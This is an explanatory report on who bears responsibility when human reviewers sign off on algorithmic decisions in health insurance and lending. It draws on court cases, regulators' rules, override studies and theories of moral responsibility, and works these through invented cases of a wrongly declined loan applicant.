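The court also ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies and training documents going back to January 2017, more than two years before the company says it began using nH Predict. The patients can then compare how staff worked with and without the program. For someone investigating a reviewer, the documents on pay and discipline may be more useful than the source code, because they can show whether employees were penalized for disagreeing with the program.

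The order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase warrants further investigation, but it doesn't show who made the decisions. The rate could have risen because doctors deferred to the program, or because the company told them to apply stricter criteria.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked to amend its formal answer to the suit (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the amendment and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

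### Laws that require a clinician to decide

The California claim against Cigna also relies on section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, under which only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care for reasons of medical necessity. The provision does not set a minimum time for the review or specify what the insurer has to record about it.

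Other rules set standards for the quality of the review. According to ProPublica, California regulations require insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland requires doctors who review claims for employers' group plans to be objective and flexible. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply.

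The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected a literal reading of the California provision, under which a doctor's signature on every denial might be enough. It treated the alleged review time as a reason to think the doctors had not made the decisions. An insurer that expects to defend its denials therefore has good reason to record which documents the doctor opened and for how long, even where the statute doesn't require it. In the Cigna case, the 1.2-second figure came from internal documents that journalists had seen. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried only a medical director's signature.

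## Overrides and responsibility in credit decisions

In lending, a recommendation often starts as a credit score, which estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. The lender picks a cut-off, the lowest score it will normally accept. An underwriter, the employee who decides on the application, can then consider factors the score leaves out. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook from an American bank regulator, explains that each bank decides how much weight to give scores and sets its cut-off according to how much risk it will accept. Two banks can therefore buy the same score for the same applicant and reach opposite decisions, each following its own policy.

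Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 615 at a bank where a manager has set the cut-off at 620. The underwriter who signs the decline may have had no say in the score or the cut-off, though she may be the only person who has seen the file.

The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), the examiners' handbook of the agency that supervises America's national banks, distinguishes two kinds of override:

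- A *high-side override* declines an applicant who met the score and every other standard criterion.
- A *low-side override* approves an applicant who missed the score or another standard criterion.

The same terms apply to pricing, where a high-side override means charging a borrower more than the bank's policy indicates and a low-side override means charging less. The hypothetical loan officer's wrong decline was not an override, because she followed the system.

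### Overrides that look fine one at a time

Suppose 100 applicants, 50 from each of two ethnic groups, score just below the cut-off. Each has held the same job for ten years, and the bank lets its underwriters approve such people if they seem reliable. One underwriter is lenient and the other is strict.

| Underwriter | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
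| Strict | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Both together | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Every approval has a sensible reason in the file, and each underwriter treats the two groups alike. Yet an applicant from group A is two and a half times as likely to get a loan as an equally qualified applicant from group B, because most of group A went to the lenient underwriter. Someone who read all of one underwriter's files would find nothing wrong. The managers bear most of the responsibility for the gap because they left the standard vague and decided which underwriter would handle which applications.

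OCC examiners look for gaps like this by comparing files across groups. For low-side overrides, they check whether the bank's reasons for approving people in the comparison group also applied to applicants from the protected group whose scores were at least as good as that of the weakest one approved. For high-side overrides, they check whether the reason for declining someone in the protected group also applied to people in the comparison group with similar or worse scores. If the overall pattern is worrying, the agency may use a statistical model instead of reading files by hand.

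The bank in the table could reply that its underwriters differ in strictness. Under the handbook, examiners should ask for proof that each underwriter was equally strict with both groups, and that both underwriters served similar proportions of the protected group. This bank could prove equal strictness but not similar proportions. Examiners should also be sceptical of a "gut feeling" unless the underwriter can name a specific fact about creditworthiness behind it.

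The handbook's warning signs include a large number of overrides, a long list of permitted reasons with no guidance on how to weigh them, and frequent use of "other" as the reason. Frequent use of "other" is weak evidence by itself, as it was in the Boston prescribing study, so an examiner should read the files before drawing a conclusion.

Staff can also change the outcome before there is a score to override. An underwriter might help one applicant document her overtime pay but enter another's income without offering the same help. To detect this, examiners following the handbook compare 50 declined applicants from the protected group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it. An override log would not show this favouritism, because it can occur even when the bank follows every score.

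### The reasons a declined applicant receives

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US law against lending discrimination. A lender that declines an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days, and must either give the specific main reasons or say that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

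The official commentary on Regulation B ties the reasons to the stage at which the application failed:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The lender declined on the score | Factors the model scored |
| The applicant passed on the score, then an underwriter declined | Factors the underwriter reviewed |
| The score fell in a grey band that settled nothing, then an underwriter declined | Both |

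An investigator can therefore use the notice to see who the lender said made the decision. If an underwriter makes a high-side override and the notice lists only scored factors, the notice is wrong and conceals her part in the decision.

A lender whose model uses hundreds of variables needs a method for choosing which few reasons to give an applicant it declines. One method the commentary accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the cut-off. OCC examiners may compare a bank's own method with the commentary's examples. They also check cases in which a low score sends an applicant to a queue with stricter standards and an underwriter there declines her. If she would have met the standards for people with better scores, the notice must also explain why her score was too low for the easier queue.

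Specific reasons for a denial can expose errors that the reviewer missed. If the hypothetical bank had told its applicant that she owed too much on an existing loan, she could have replied that she had repaid it. She would not have known to correct this if the bank had written only that her score was insufficient.

### What American regulators stopped checking

The totals in the underwriters' table could also arise without unequal treatment. Suppose both underwriters approve half of the applicants with ten years in one job, but group A has 50 such applicants and group B has only 20. The bank again approves 25 from group A and 10 from group B. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another. Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, whether consciously or not.

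In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. That July, the OCC's bulletin *Fair Lending* (2025) instructed examiners to stop checking for disparate impact, while reviews for disparate treatment continued. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, followed with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the rule states that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

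The CFPB argues that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit a disparate-impact test, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a consumer-law group's critique, objects that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently held the opposite for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that state laws have not changed.

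Override files are still a natural place to find disparate treatment, but fewer people may be comparing them. The CFPB supervises ECOA compliance at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that this supervision now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The underwriters' table contains no such evidence because the gap appears only when someone compares the two groups, so at a large bank it could go unnoticed.

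Where examiners do compare files, the change directs more of their attention to people. Examiners are no longer concerned about a cut-off that rejects most of one group if the bank applies it evenly, but they are still concerned about underwriters who override it unevenly. A bank could reduce that risk by discouraging overrides altogether, but this would also stop its underwriters from correcting the score's mistakes.

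### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has placed more responsibility on the company that produces the score. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a German bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to erase data about her and wanted to know how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. A court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU, which ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023.

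Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects, so the Court had to establish three things:

1. **There was a decision.** The Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. **It was solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA had produced the score by profiling.
3. **It significantly affected her.** The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and that a low one led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

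The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, OQ could not then have used her right to an explanation against SCHUFA. The bank would probably not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a person does not have to invoke it. An agency in SCHUFA's position must therefore rely on one of the article's exceptions. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

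The lender is still responsible for how its staff use a credit score after the ruling, but the credit agency is now responsible for the score itself. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, writes that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the agency "rather than just on the lender". This is uncomfortable for the agency because its duties now depend on the behaviour of people it does not employ. If one lender declines nearly everyone with a low score and another regularly approves such applicants after reading their files, the same score could be an automated decision at the first lender and only information at the second.

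Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling to mean that human involvement made no difference where staff followed the scores almost every time. This interpretation fits staff who rubber-stamp scores better than underwriters who assess each file themselves and usually agree with a good score. The Court did not have to distinguish between the two. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of the facts and set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

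### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

On 27 February 2025 the same court ruled in case C-203/22 on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data had gone into the assessment and how they had been used. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

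If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the affected person's interest in an explanation. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

The most useful explanation for the invented applicant would have been that the system would have recommended approval without the £6,000 debt. She could then have seen that the mistake was in the data. It would not have explained why the officer accepted the recommendation when the repayment letter was in the file, so the bank would still have to account for that decision.

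### What lenders do with discretion

These rules assume that a person's judgement is worth having. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested this with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. All used a platform whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, about half the firms, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information". None of the firms knew they were in an experiment.

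Firms with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than the control group did. They made many small cuts to some customers' credit and fewer but larger increases to others', without lending more in total. Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than in the control group, and debts became less likely to go to a collection agency.

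The gain was concentrated among customers on whom the model had little data, namely private companies with no social media accounts. Discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies that used social media. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, payment performance got worse with the slider. The firms may have accepted that risk on purpose, since their orders rose by 68% more than the control group's. A reviewer whose decision looks wrong on the measure the model predicts may have been pursuing another of her employer's goals.

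Two months is a short time to judge credit. Costello was also on the platform's advisory board. Costello and colleagues had to infer the overrides from the amounts lent, because the platform did not save the slider's movements. Many firms needed the platform's credit report to approve a loan, and moving the slider changed the limit in that report. An investigator who read the report later might have mistaken a limit set by a manager for the model's recommendation.

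In a randomised experiment in car lending, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025, *Rise of the Machines*) found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on complex and risky ones. This can be reconciled with the slider experiment. The algorithm is better at handling the large amount of data in a complex file, while the suppliers' advantage was with customers who had thin files but whom they knew from doing business with them.

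#### Sixty-one per cent against the machine

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans from a Chinese small-business lender. An AI model recommended whether to approve each application and on what terms. The lender then randomly assigned the application to a loan officer, who met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. In 61% of the approved loans, the officer had overridden a recommendation to decline.

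The researchers estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions and would have earned 12,109 under the AI's recommendations. The officers did worse than the AI on about 43% of loans. The AI's figure rests on the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms. The officers lent 27% more per loan on average, and differences in loan size explained most of the differences in profit. Once the researchers accounted for size, interest rate and length, overriding a decline had no significant link with profit. The study is therefore weak evidence that the officers were good at choosing which of the AI's declines to override.

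The study compared profit from overrides with profit under the AI's recommendations. The difference was higher by about 0.5% of the loan amount when the officer's notes recorded that relatives would help to repay. It was lower by 1% of the loan amount when the officer and the borrower came from the same hometown, which suggests favouritism.

Chen and colleagues also treat an officer's request for documents the AI had already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion, and they associate such requests with lower profit. But a careful reviewer might make the same request because something in the case looked wrong. The association was no longer significant once the researchers included their other measures, so it is a poor reason to discourage officers from checking the AI's inputs.

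#### Disagreeing at the right time

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) is the most direct test of overriding in consumer credit. Evaluators reviewed loan applications with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of well-aimed corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

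Showing evaluators the rationale hardly changed how often they overrode the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. They were most likely to intervene usefully when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict each other. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, where decisions improved when evaluators had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. A bank that hides the rationale from its officers therefore makes it harder for them to find errors, and may later blame them for missing those errors.

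### The outcomes nobody sees

According to Lu, working with the algorithm mainly reduced wrongful rejections. Ordinary loan records cannot show this kind of improvement, because a declined applicant has no loan to repay or default on.

This distorts an underwriter's record. Suppose she makes 100 low-side overrides and 12 of the borrowers default. She also makes 100 high-side overrides, declining 93 applicants who would have repaid. The bank will record the 12 defaults but not the 93 good customers it lost. If it judges her on defaults, she can improve her figures by approving fewer applicants below the cut-off and declining more above it.

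A bank that trains its next model on past loans learns about people below the cut-off only from low-side overrides, where underwriters approved applicants despite their scores. Underwriters chose these borrowers because they had something else in their favour, so these borrowers probably repay more often than other people with the same scores would.

The Chinese study had no records of rejected applications, because the country's privacy law barred the company from keeping them. Chen and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since the company told them that officers rarely rejected anyone the AI had approved. That may be true, but nobody can check it without the rejected files. The law also removed evidence that some applicants might have needed to show unfair treatment.

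One remedy is to lend to some people who would normally be declined. In a Nigerian trial described by Innovations for Poverty Action, a random half of applicants for digital loans were approved whatever their credit score. The initial limits ran from 1,000 to 13,000 naira, or roughly $3 to $36, so each default cost little. With larger loans, a bank could limit the cost by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, though some of them would end up with debts they could not repay.

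A bank that assigns applications at random can also learn from differences between its underwriters. Suppose a lenient underwriter approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 42 default, while a strict one approves 600 of 1,000 and 30 default. The lenient underwriter's extra 100 loans brought 12 extra defaults, which suggests that about 88% of the applicants only she would approve do repay. This assumes that she would also have approved everyone the strict underwriter did, and that the two are equally good at telling safe applicants from risky ones.

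This gives the bank an average for a group of applicants but cannot establish whether a particular one would have repaid.

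## When a reviewer can fairly be held responsible

An average also cannot show whether the loan officer deserves blame for one wrong decline, because that depends on what she could have known and done when she made the decision, and on how she came to be in that position.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for overseeing an AI system effectively. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. A reviewer can reliably prevent a harm only if she has an action available that would prevent it, knows enough to choose that action, is in a fit state to carry it out, and wants to.

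### The four conditions

| Condition | Question for the investigator | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Could she have stopped the decline, and would her change have lasted? | Override rule in force that day; what happened to earlier overrides; when the letter went out |
| Epistemic access | Could she have found out that the recommendation was wrong? | Saved screen; contents of the file; training; time available |
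| Self-control | Was she in a state to pay attention and act on what she knew? | Shift length, breaks and queue; her own account |
| Fitting intentions | Was she trying to get the decision right? | Her stated reason; rules on pay and targets; messages from managers |

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for her decisions, meaning that she can fairly be praised or blamed for them, if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Whether she deserves blame then depends on how she used them. Doing the job well also requires fitting intentions. An officer who declined applicants out of racial prejudice would be useless as a safeguard, but fully responsible for the declines. A lack of power, access or self-control may therefore excuse a reviewer, but bad intentions never do.

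The reviewer must have real *causal power*. Sterz and colleagues, like Faas and colleagues, exclude options that change nothing. If a manager reversed all of the last 30 overrides, the officer's override button was probably such an option. An unattractive option still counts, so she had causal power even if overriding meant an awkward conversation with her manager. How bad the consequences of overriding must be before they excuse her is a matter of judgement.

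*Epistemic access* does not require perfect knowledge. The officer must know that the model can count a debt someone has already repaid, but she doesn't need to know how it weighs debts. Cases are harder when she could have looked at evidence but didn't. If the repayment letter was one click away and she had time to read it, she had access to it even if she didn't open it.

*Self-control* is the hardest to establish, because logs do not record attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing two hundred similar applications with one error among them may be nearly as uneventful. Deciding quickly does not by itself show a lack of self-control, since a factory worker who hits a stop button in a split second is still acting deliberately.

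*Fitting intentions* can weaken when a person has two tasks that can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. The bank puts an officer in a similar position when it ties her bonus to the number of completed applications.

All four conditions come in degrees, and more than one party can meet them. If the bank had the power and knowledge to prevent the wrong decline, it is responsible too. This account does not treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so blaming the officer does not reduce the bank's responsibility. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their definition as a legal test.

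### Whoever signs must answer

Many organisations assume that the person who signs a decision is responsible for it. The strongest argument for this view distinguishes answering for a harm from being to blame for it. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) describes the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's account, in which a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to prevent it.

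The standard example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He still owes the family an explanation and an apology, because drivers have a duty not to hit people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected to be behind it owes neither, because they had no duty to guard against breaking vases.

The loan officer resembles the driver. The bank's procedure required her to check the file, and the decline went out because she signed it. On this view, she owes the applicant an explanation even if the software was at fault. The fact that nobody can see inside the model does not excuse her, since doctors often cannot fully explain their own judgements either, and patients still hold them to account.

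Some defenders of this view add that people who choose to use an opaque tool accept the risk of its errors. That may be fair to a doctor who decides to consult an AI system, but the bank, not the loan officer, chose the system she uses, so this argument mainly supports holding the bank responsible.

A reviewer's explanation can also be good enough that no further answer is needed. A doctor might say that the tool was more accurate than she was, so following it was in the patient's interest. Giubilini reports the objection that this assumes, without showing, that relying on the better tool satisfies a professional's duty. The objection is stronger when the file contains evidence against the tool's answer. A system that outperforms loan officers on average may still be wrong about an applicant whose letter shows that the system counted a debt she had already repaid.

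Signing a decision doesn't necessarily make it the reviewer's own. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) distinguishes who is to blame for a decision, whose decision it was, and who can justify it. His example is Susan, a recruiter who follows a ranking tool without knowing how it weighs work experience against other skills, or how it treats a candidate's commitment to diversity. Her choice then reflects values she has never endorsed, even if the tool makes no errors. A credit model similarly contains somebody's view of how much risk is acceptable. A credit officer who has never seen that view may be the right person to apologise for declining an application, but not to defend the policy behind it.

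### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that machines do some harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, and someone who operates it as the manual specifies accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

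Machines that keep learning after delivery don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since the sale and nobody could have predicted what it would do that day.

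Matthias rejects the idea of appointing a reviewer for a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If every machine could have an expert to check it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. He adds that supervision can be impossible for economic as well as technical reasons. The economic reasons matter most in lending, because a bank that buys a system to save its officers' time cannot also have them examine every file as carefully as before. An officer's signature then makes her appear responsible for a decision she does not control, but the responsibility gap remains.

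Part of the reply is that "economically impossible" usually means that someone decided not to pay. The bank could hire more officers or process fewer applications. The managers who chose to do neither controlled that choice and can be held responsible for it.

Banks can also predict how many errors will occur without knowing which recommendations will be wrong. If an audit shows how many wrong recommendations officers let through and the bank changes nothing, it is knowingly running a process with that error rate. The bank's managers are answerable for the process, so its error rate is what matters in judging them. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they offer no guarantee against any single error, which is true, but the managers' responsibility for the process doesn't depend on such a guarantee.

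The wrong decline is also not a good example of a responsibility gap, because the credit model's rules stay fixed between versions and a letter in the file contradicted its recommendation.

*The Accountability Horizon* calls people who consider the gap unbridgeable "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists". Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, instead find that clinical decision support has several candidates for responsibility rather than none. That describes the loan desk better, since the officer can point to the quota, the manager who set it can point to the officer's signature, and both can point to the developer.

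Some harms may still be nobody's fault. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Society bears the cost in such cases, for instance through taxes or insurance. A bank can likewise compensate an applicant without finding anyone to blame.

### Tracing responsibility to managers and designers

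Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* mainly about weapons but intended their account to apply more widely. They argue that meaningful human control requires more than having a person present, or even able to intervene, and they propose two necessary conditions for it.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. They describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A credit model fails similarly if it responds to an old database entry rather than to whether the applicant still owes the money.

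The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap. At the bank, the developer's engineers might know that debt records can be weeks out of date, while the officer knows that she answers for declines but believes the records are current. Showing the record's date on her screen would help to close that gap.

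#### Agreeing to sign unread

Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to a pilot locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision. He may be responsible if he could have checked the system beforehand and didn't.

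A reviewer who says she had no time to read a file can still fairly be held responsible if she had agreed to sign files unread. She made that choice earlier, when she wasn't under pressure and could foresee that some applicants would suffer for it, so she can't blame the AI's recommendation.

How much blame she deserves depends on what else she could have done. An investigator should find out when she realised that she could not read the files, whether she could refuse or report the workload, and what happened to colleagues who did. If she wrote to her manager in March that 200 files a day was too many, and he left the quota in place, most of the responsibility for the unread files passes to him. Silence is weak evidence that she agreed to the quota, particularly if she had reason to fear for her job. If she routinely ticked a compulsory box stating that she had read files she hadn't opened,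 both she and the bank bear more responsibility.

The bank had an earlier and better opportunity to take precautions than the officer did. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who set an AI agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Their paper is about agents that take many steps without approval, but their reasoning also suits a bank that set the quota and the override rule before the officer opened any files.

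If tracing is taken too far, it leads from the officer to her manager, the board, the developer and the credit agency that supplied the data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and is sometimes not responsible for an accident because one of them failed. A workable limit is to apply the conditions from Sterz and colleagues to each person in turn, and not hold responsible anyone who could neither have known about the problem nor changed anything.

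### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies put blame in the wrong place. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe and give agencies and vendors someone else to blame.

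He argues that this lets organisations promote an algorithm's strengths while using human review to deflect criticism of its limits. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limits, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

Green's main example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the technology blamed its users. The police chief also blamed the investigation, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use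 such a system.

Green adds that even if reviewers were reliable, oversight rules would still draw attention away from the leaders who made the important choices. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an AI agent and treats her approvals as evidence that the design of the oversight failed. It also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its work.

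The evidence on reviewers is not uniform enough for Green's argument to excuse all of them. Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed and point to cases in which people did catch a system's errors. A reviewer with time, training and a clear contradiction in the file may be able to do the job. General findings about reviewers are a reason to doubt the bank's process, but they do not show that this officer was unable to read this letter. Green's concession about the Detroit investigators allows for some blame at both levels.

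He proposes that a government agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Banks are not government agencies, but asking for the same evidence is a fair way to judge a bank's share of the responsibility. A bank that never checked whether its officers could catch errors has little standing to blame an officer who missed one. Kroll and colleagues sensibly suggest that investigators start by assuming that people working in a system generally act in good faith on the information they have.

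### Three versions of the wrong decline

In all three versions below, the applicant has repaid a £6,000 loan, the file contains the letter confirming the repayment, and the bank declines her application.

| What happened | Officer | Bank, as deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer accepted a recommendation to decline in 20 seconds, under a quota | Some blame, because she knew she had not read the file | Most of the blame, for a quota that left no time to read | Blame if it knew that debt records could be out of date and gave no warning |
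| Officer accepted a recommendation to decline after a six-minute review | Owes an explanation; little or no blame | Must put the decision right; blame if it gave officers no way to query a document | Blame if it knew that debt records could be out of date and gave no warning |
| Officer overrode a correct recommendation to approve | Most of the blame | Some blame if it hid the system's reasons or punished only bad approvals | Little or none |

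#### Twenty seconds under a quota

The officer has a quota of 200 applications and loses her bonus if she leaves any unfinished. With 15 minutes of her shift left, she still has 45 applications to do, which leaves 20 seconds for each. Even a fast colleague would need 40 seconds to read the credit summary and the letter.

She had the power to override the recommendation, but in 20 seconds she had no real access to the evidence. She deserves some blame because she knew she hadn't reviewed the application and could have left it until the next day, even though she would have lost the bonus. The bank deserves more, because it set the quota, tied the bonus to it, and could have seen from its own timestamps what officers were doing at the end of the day.

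The timestamps may also show why she had 45 applications left. If the morning's files were unusually long, the quota caused the shortage of time, but if she took a two-hour lunch, she caused much of it herself, as with the drunk driver.

The four positions differ most over this version. On the view that the signer is responsible, she owes the applicant an explanation and has no good one to give. Matthias's argument suggests that proper review was never economically possible, so her signature cannot make her responsible. Tracing places responsibility on whoever set the quota. Green would object to disciplining her while that person keeps the quota. Tracing and Green's position are more convincing, since most other officers would have produced the same result under that quota.

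#### A real review that went wrong

This time the officer spends six minutes on the application. She reads the letter and notices that its account number differs from the one in the credit summary. She concludes that the letter concerns another loan, writes that down as her reason, and accepts the recommendation. In fact, the lender had renumbered its accounts after a merger.

She met all four conditions, so she is responsible for the decision, but there seems little to blame her for. She might deserve some blame if most competent colleagues would have telephoned the lender. Otherwise she is like the lorry driver, and owes the applicant an explanation and probably an apology. The bank should reconsider the application and compensate the applicant for any loss, whether or not anyone was at fault.

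Once the officer has explained herself, Matthias's account allows the investigator to stop and let the bank bear the cost, whereas tracing gives the investigator a reason to ask why the system still listed the debt. If the developer knew that lenders often report repayments late, and neither warned the bank nor displayed the date of the record, it deserves blame even though the officer worked carefully. If the lender just failed to report this one repayment, the developer may have done nothing wrong either.

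#### Overriding a correct recommendation

In the third version, the system has the updated record and recommends approval. The officer finds an older credit report in the file that lists the loan as unpaid. She has four minutes to spare but doesn't open the letter. She overrides the recommendation and gives "£6,000 loan still owed" as her reason.

Under all the positions, she can bear a substantial share of the responsibility. She had the power to decide, the evidence, and enough time to read it. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise, because the machine did what it should have done and a person changed the result.

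Even so, the officer's override has to be judged on what she knew at the time. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Technology-Assisted Care in Neurodegenerative Disease* notes that without a clear standard for using a system, it is hard to say whether a doctor was unreasonable to disregard it. The system's known error rate also matters, as it does when a radiologist dismisses an AI system's flag. If the bank's system had often treated unpaid loans as repaid, the officer had good reason to doubt it, but that doubt was a reason to open the letter before declining anyone.

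The bank's share of the responsibility depends on what it showed her and what it rewarded. If her screen showed only "approve", and not that the loan had been repaid, the bank withheld the fact that would have corrected her. Green would go further, citing evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions have inflated detention rates by frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants. A bank that lets officers override recommendations without testing whether their overrides improve decisions takes a similar risk with its applicants.

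The override is also easier to prove mistaken, because the officer who made it left a reason that anyone can check and find false, while the officer who accepted after 20 seconds left none.

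## Calculating the reviewer's share in a decision

Two investigators could agree that the bank deserves "most of the blame" and still mean different shares. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to quantify one part of the problem, the reviewer's causal responsibility. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they calculate a person's average share in the outcomes of many decisions. In 2023 they added two measures for a single decision.

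### Entropy and the average share

The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles it. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. If a bank declines 30% of applications, its decisions have an entropy of 0.88 bits. That is a little less than the coin, since someone who always guessed "approved" would be right 70% of the time. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, the formula is

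*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

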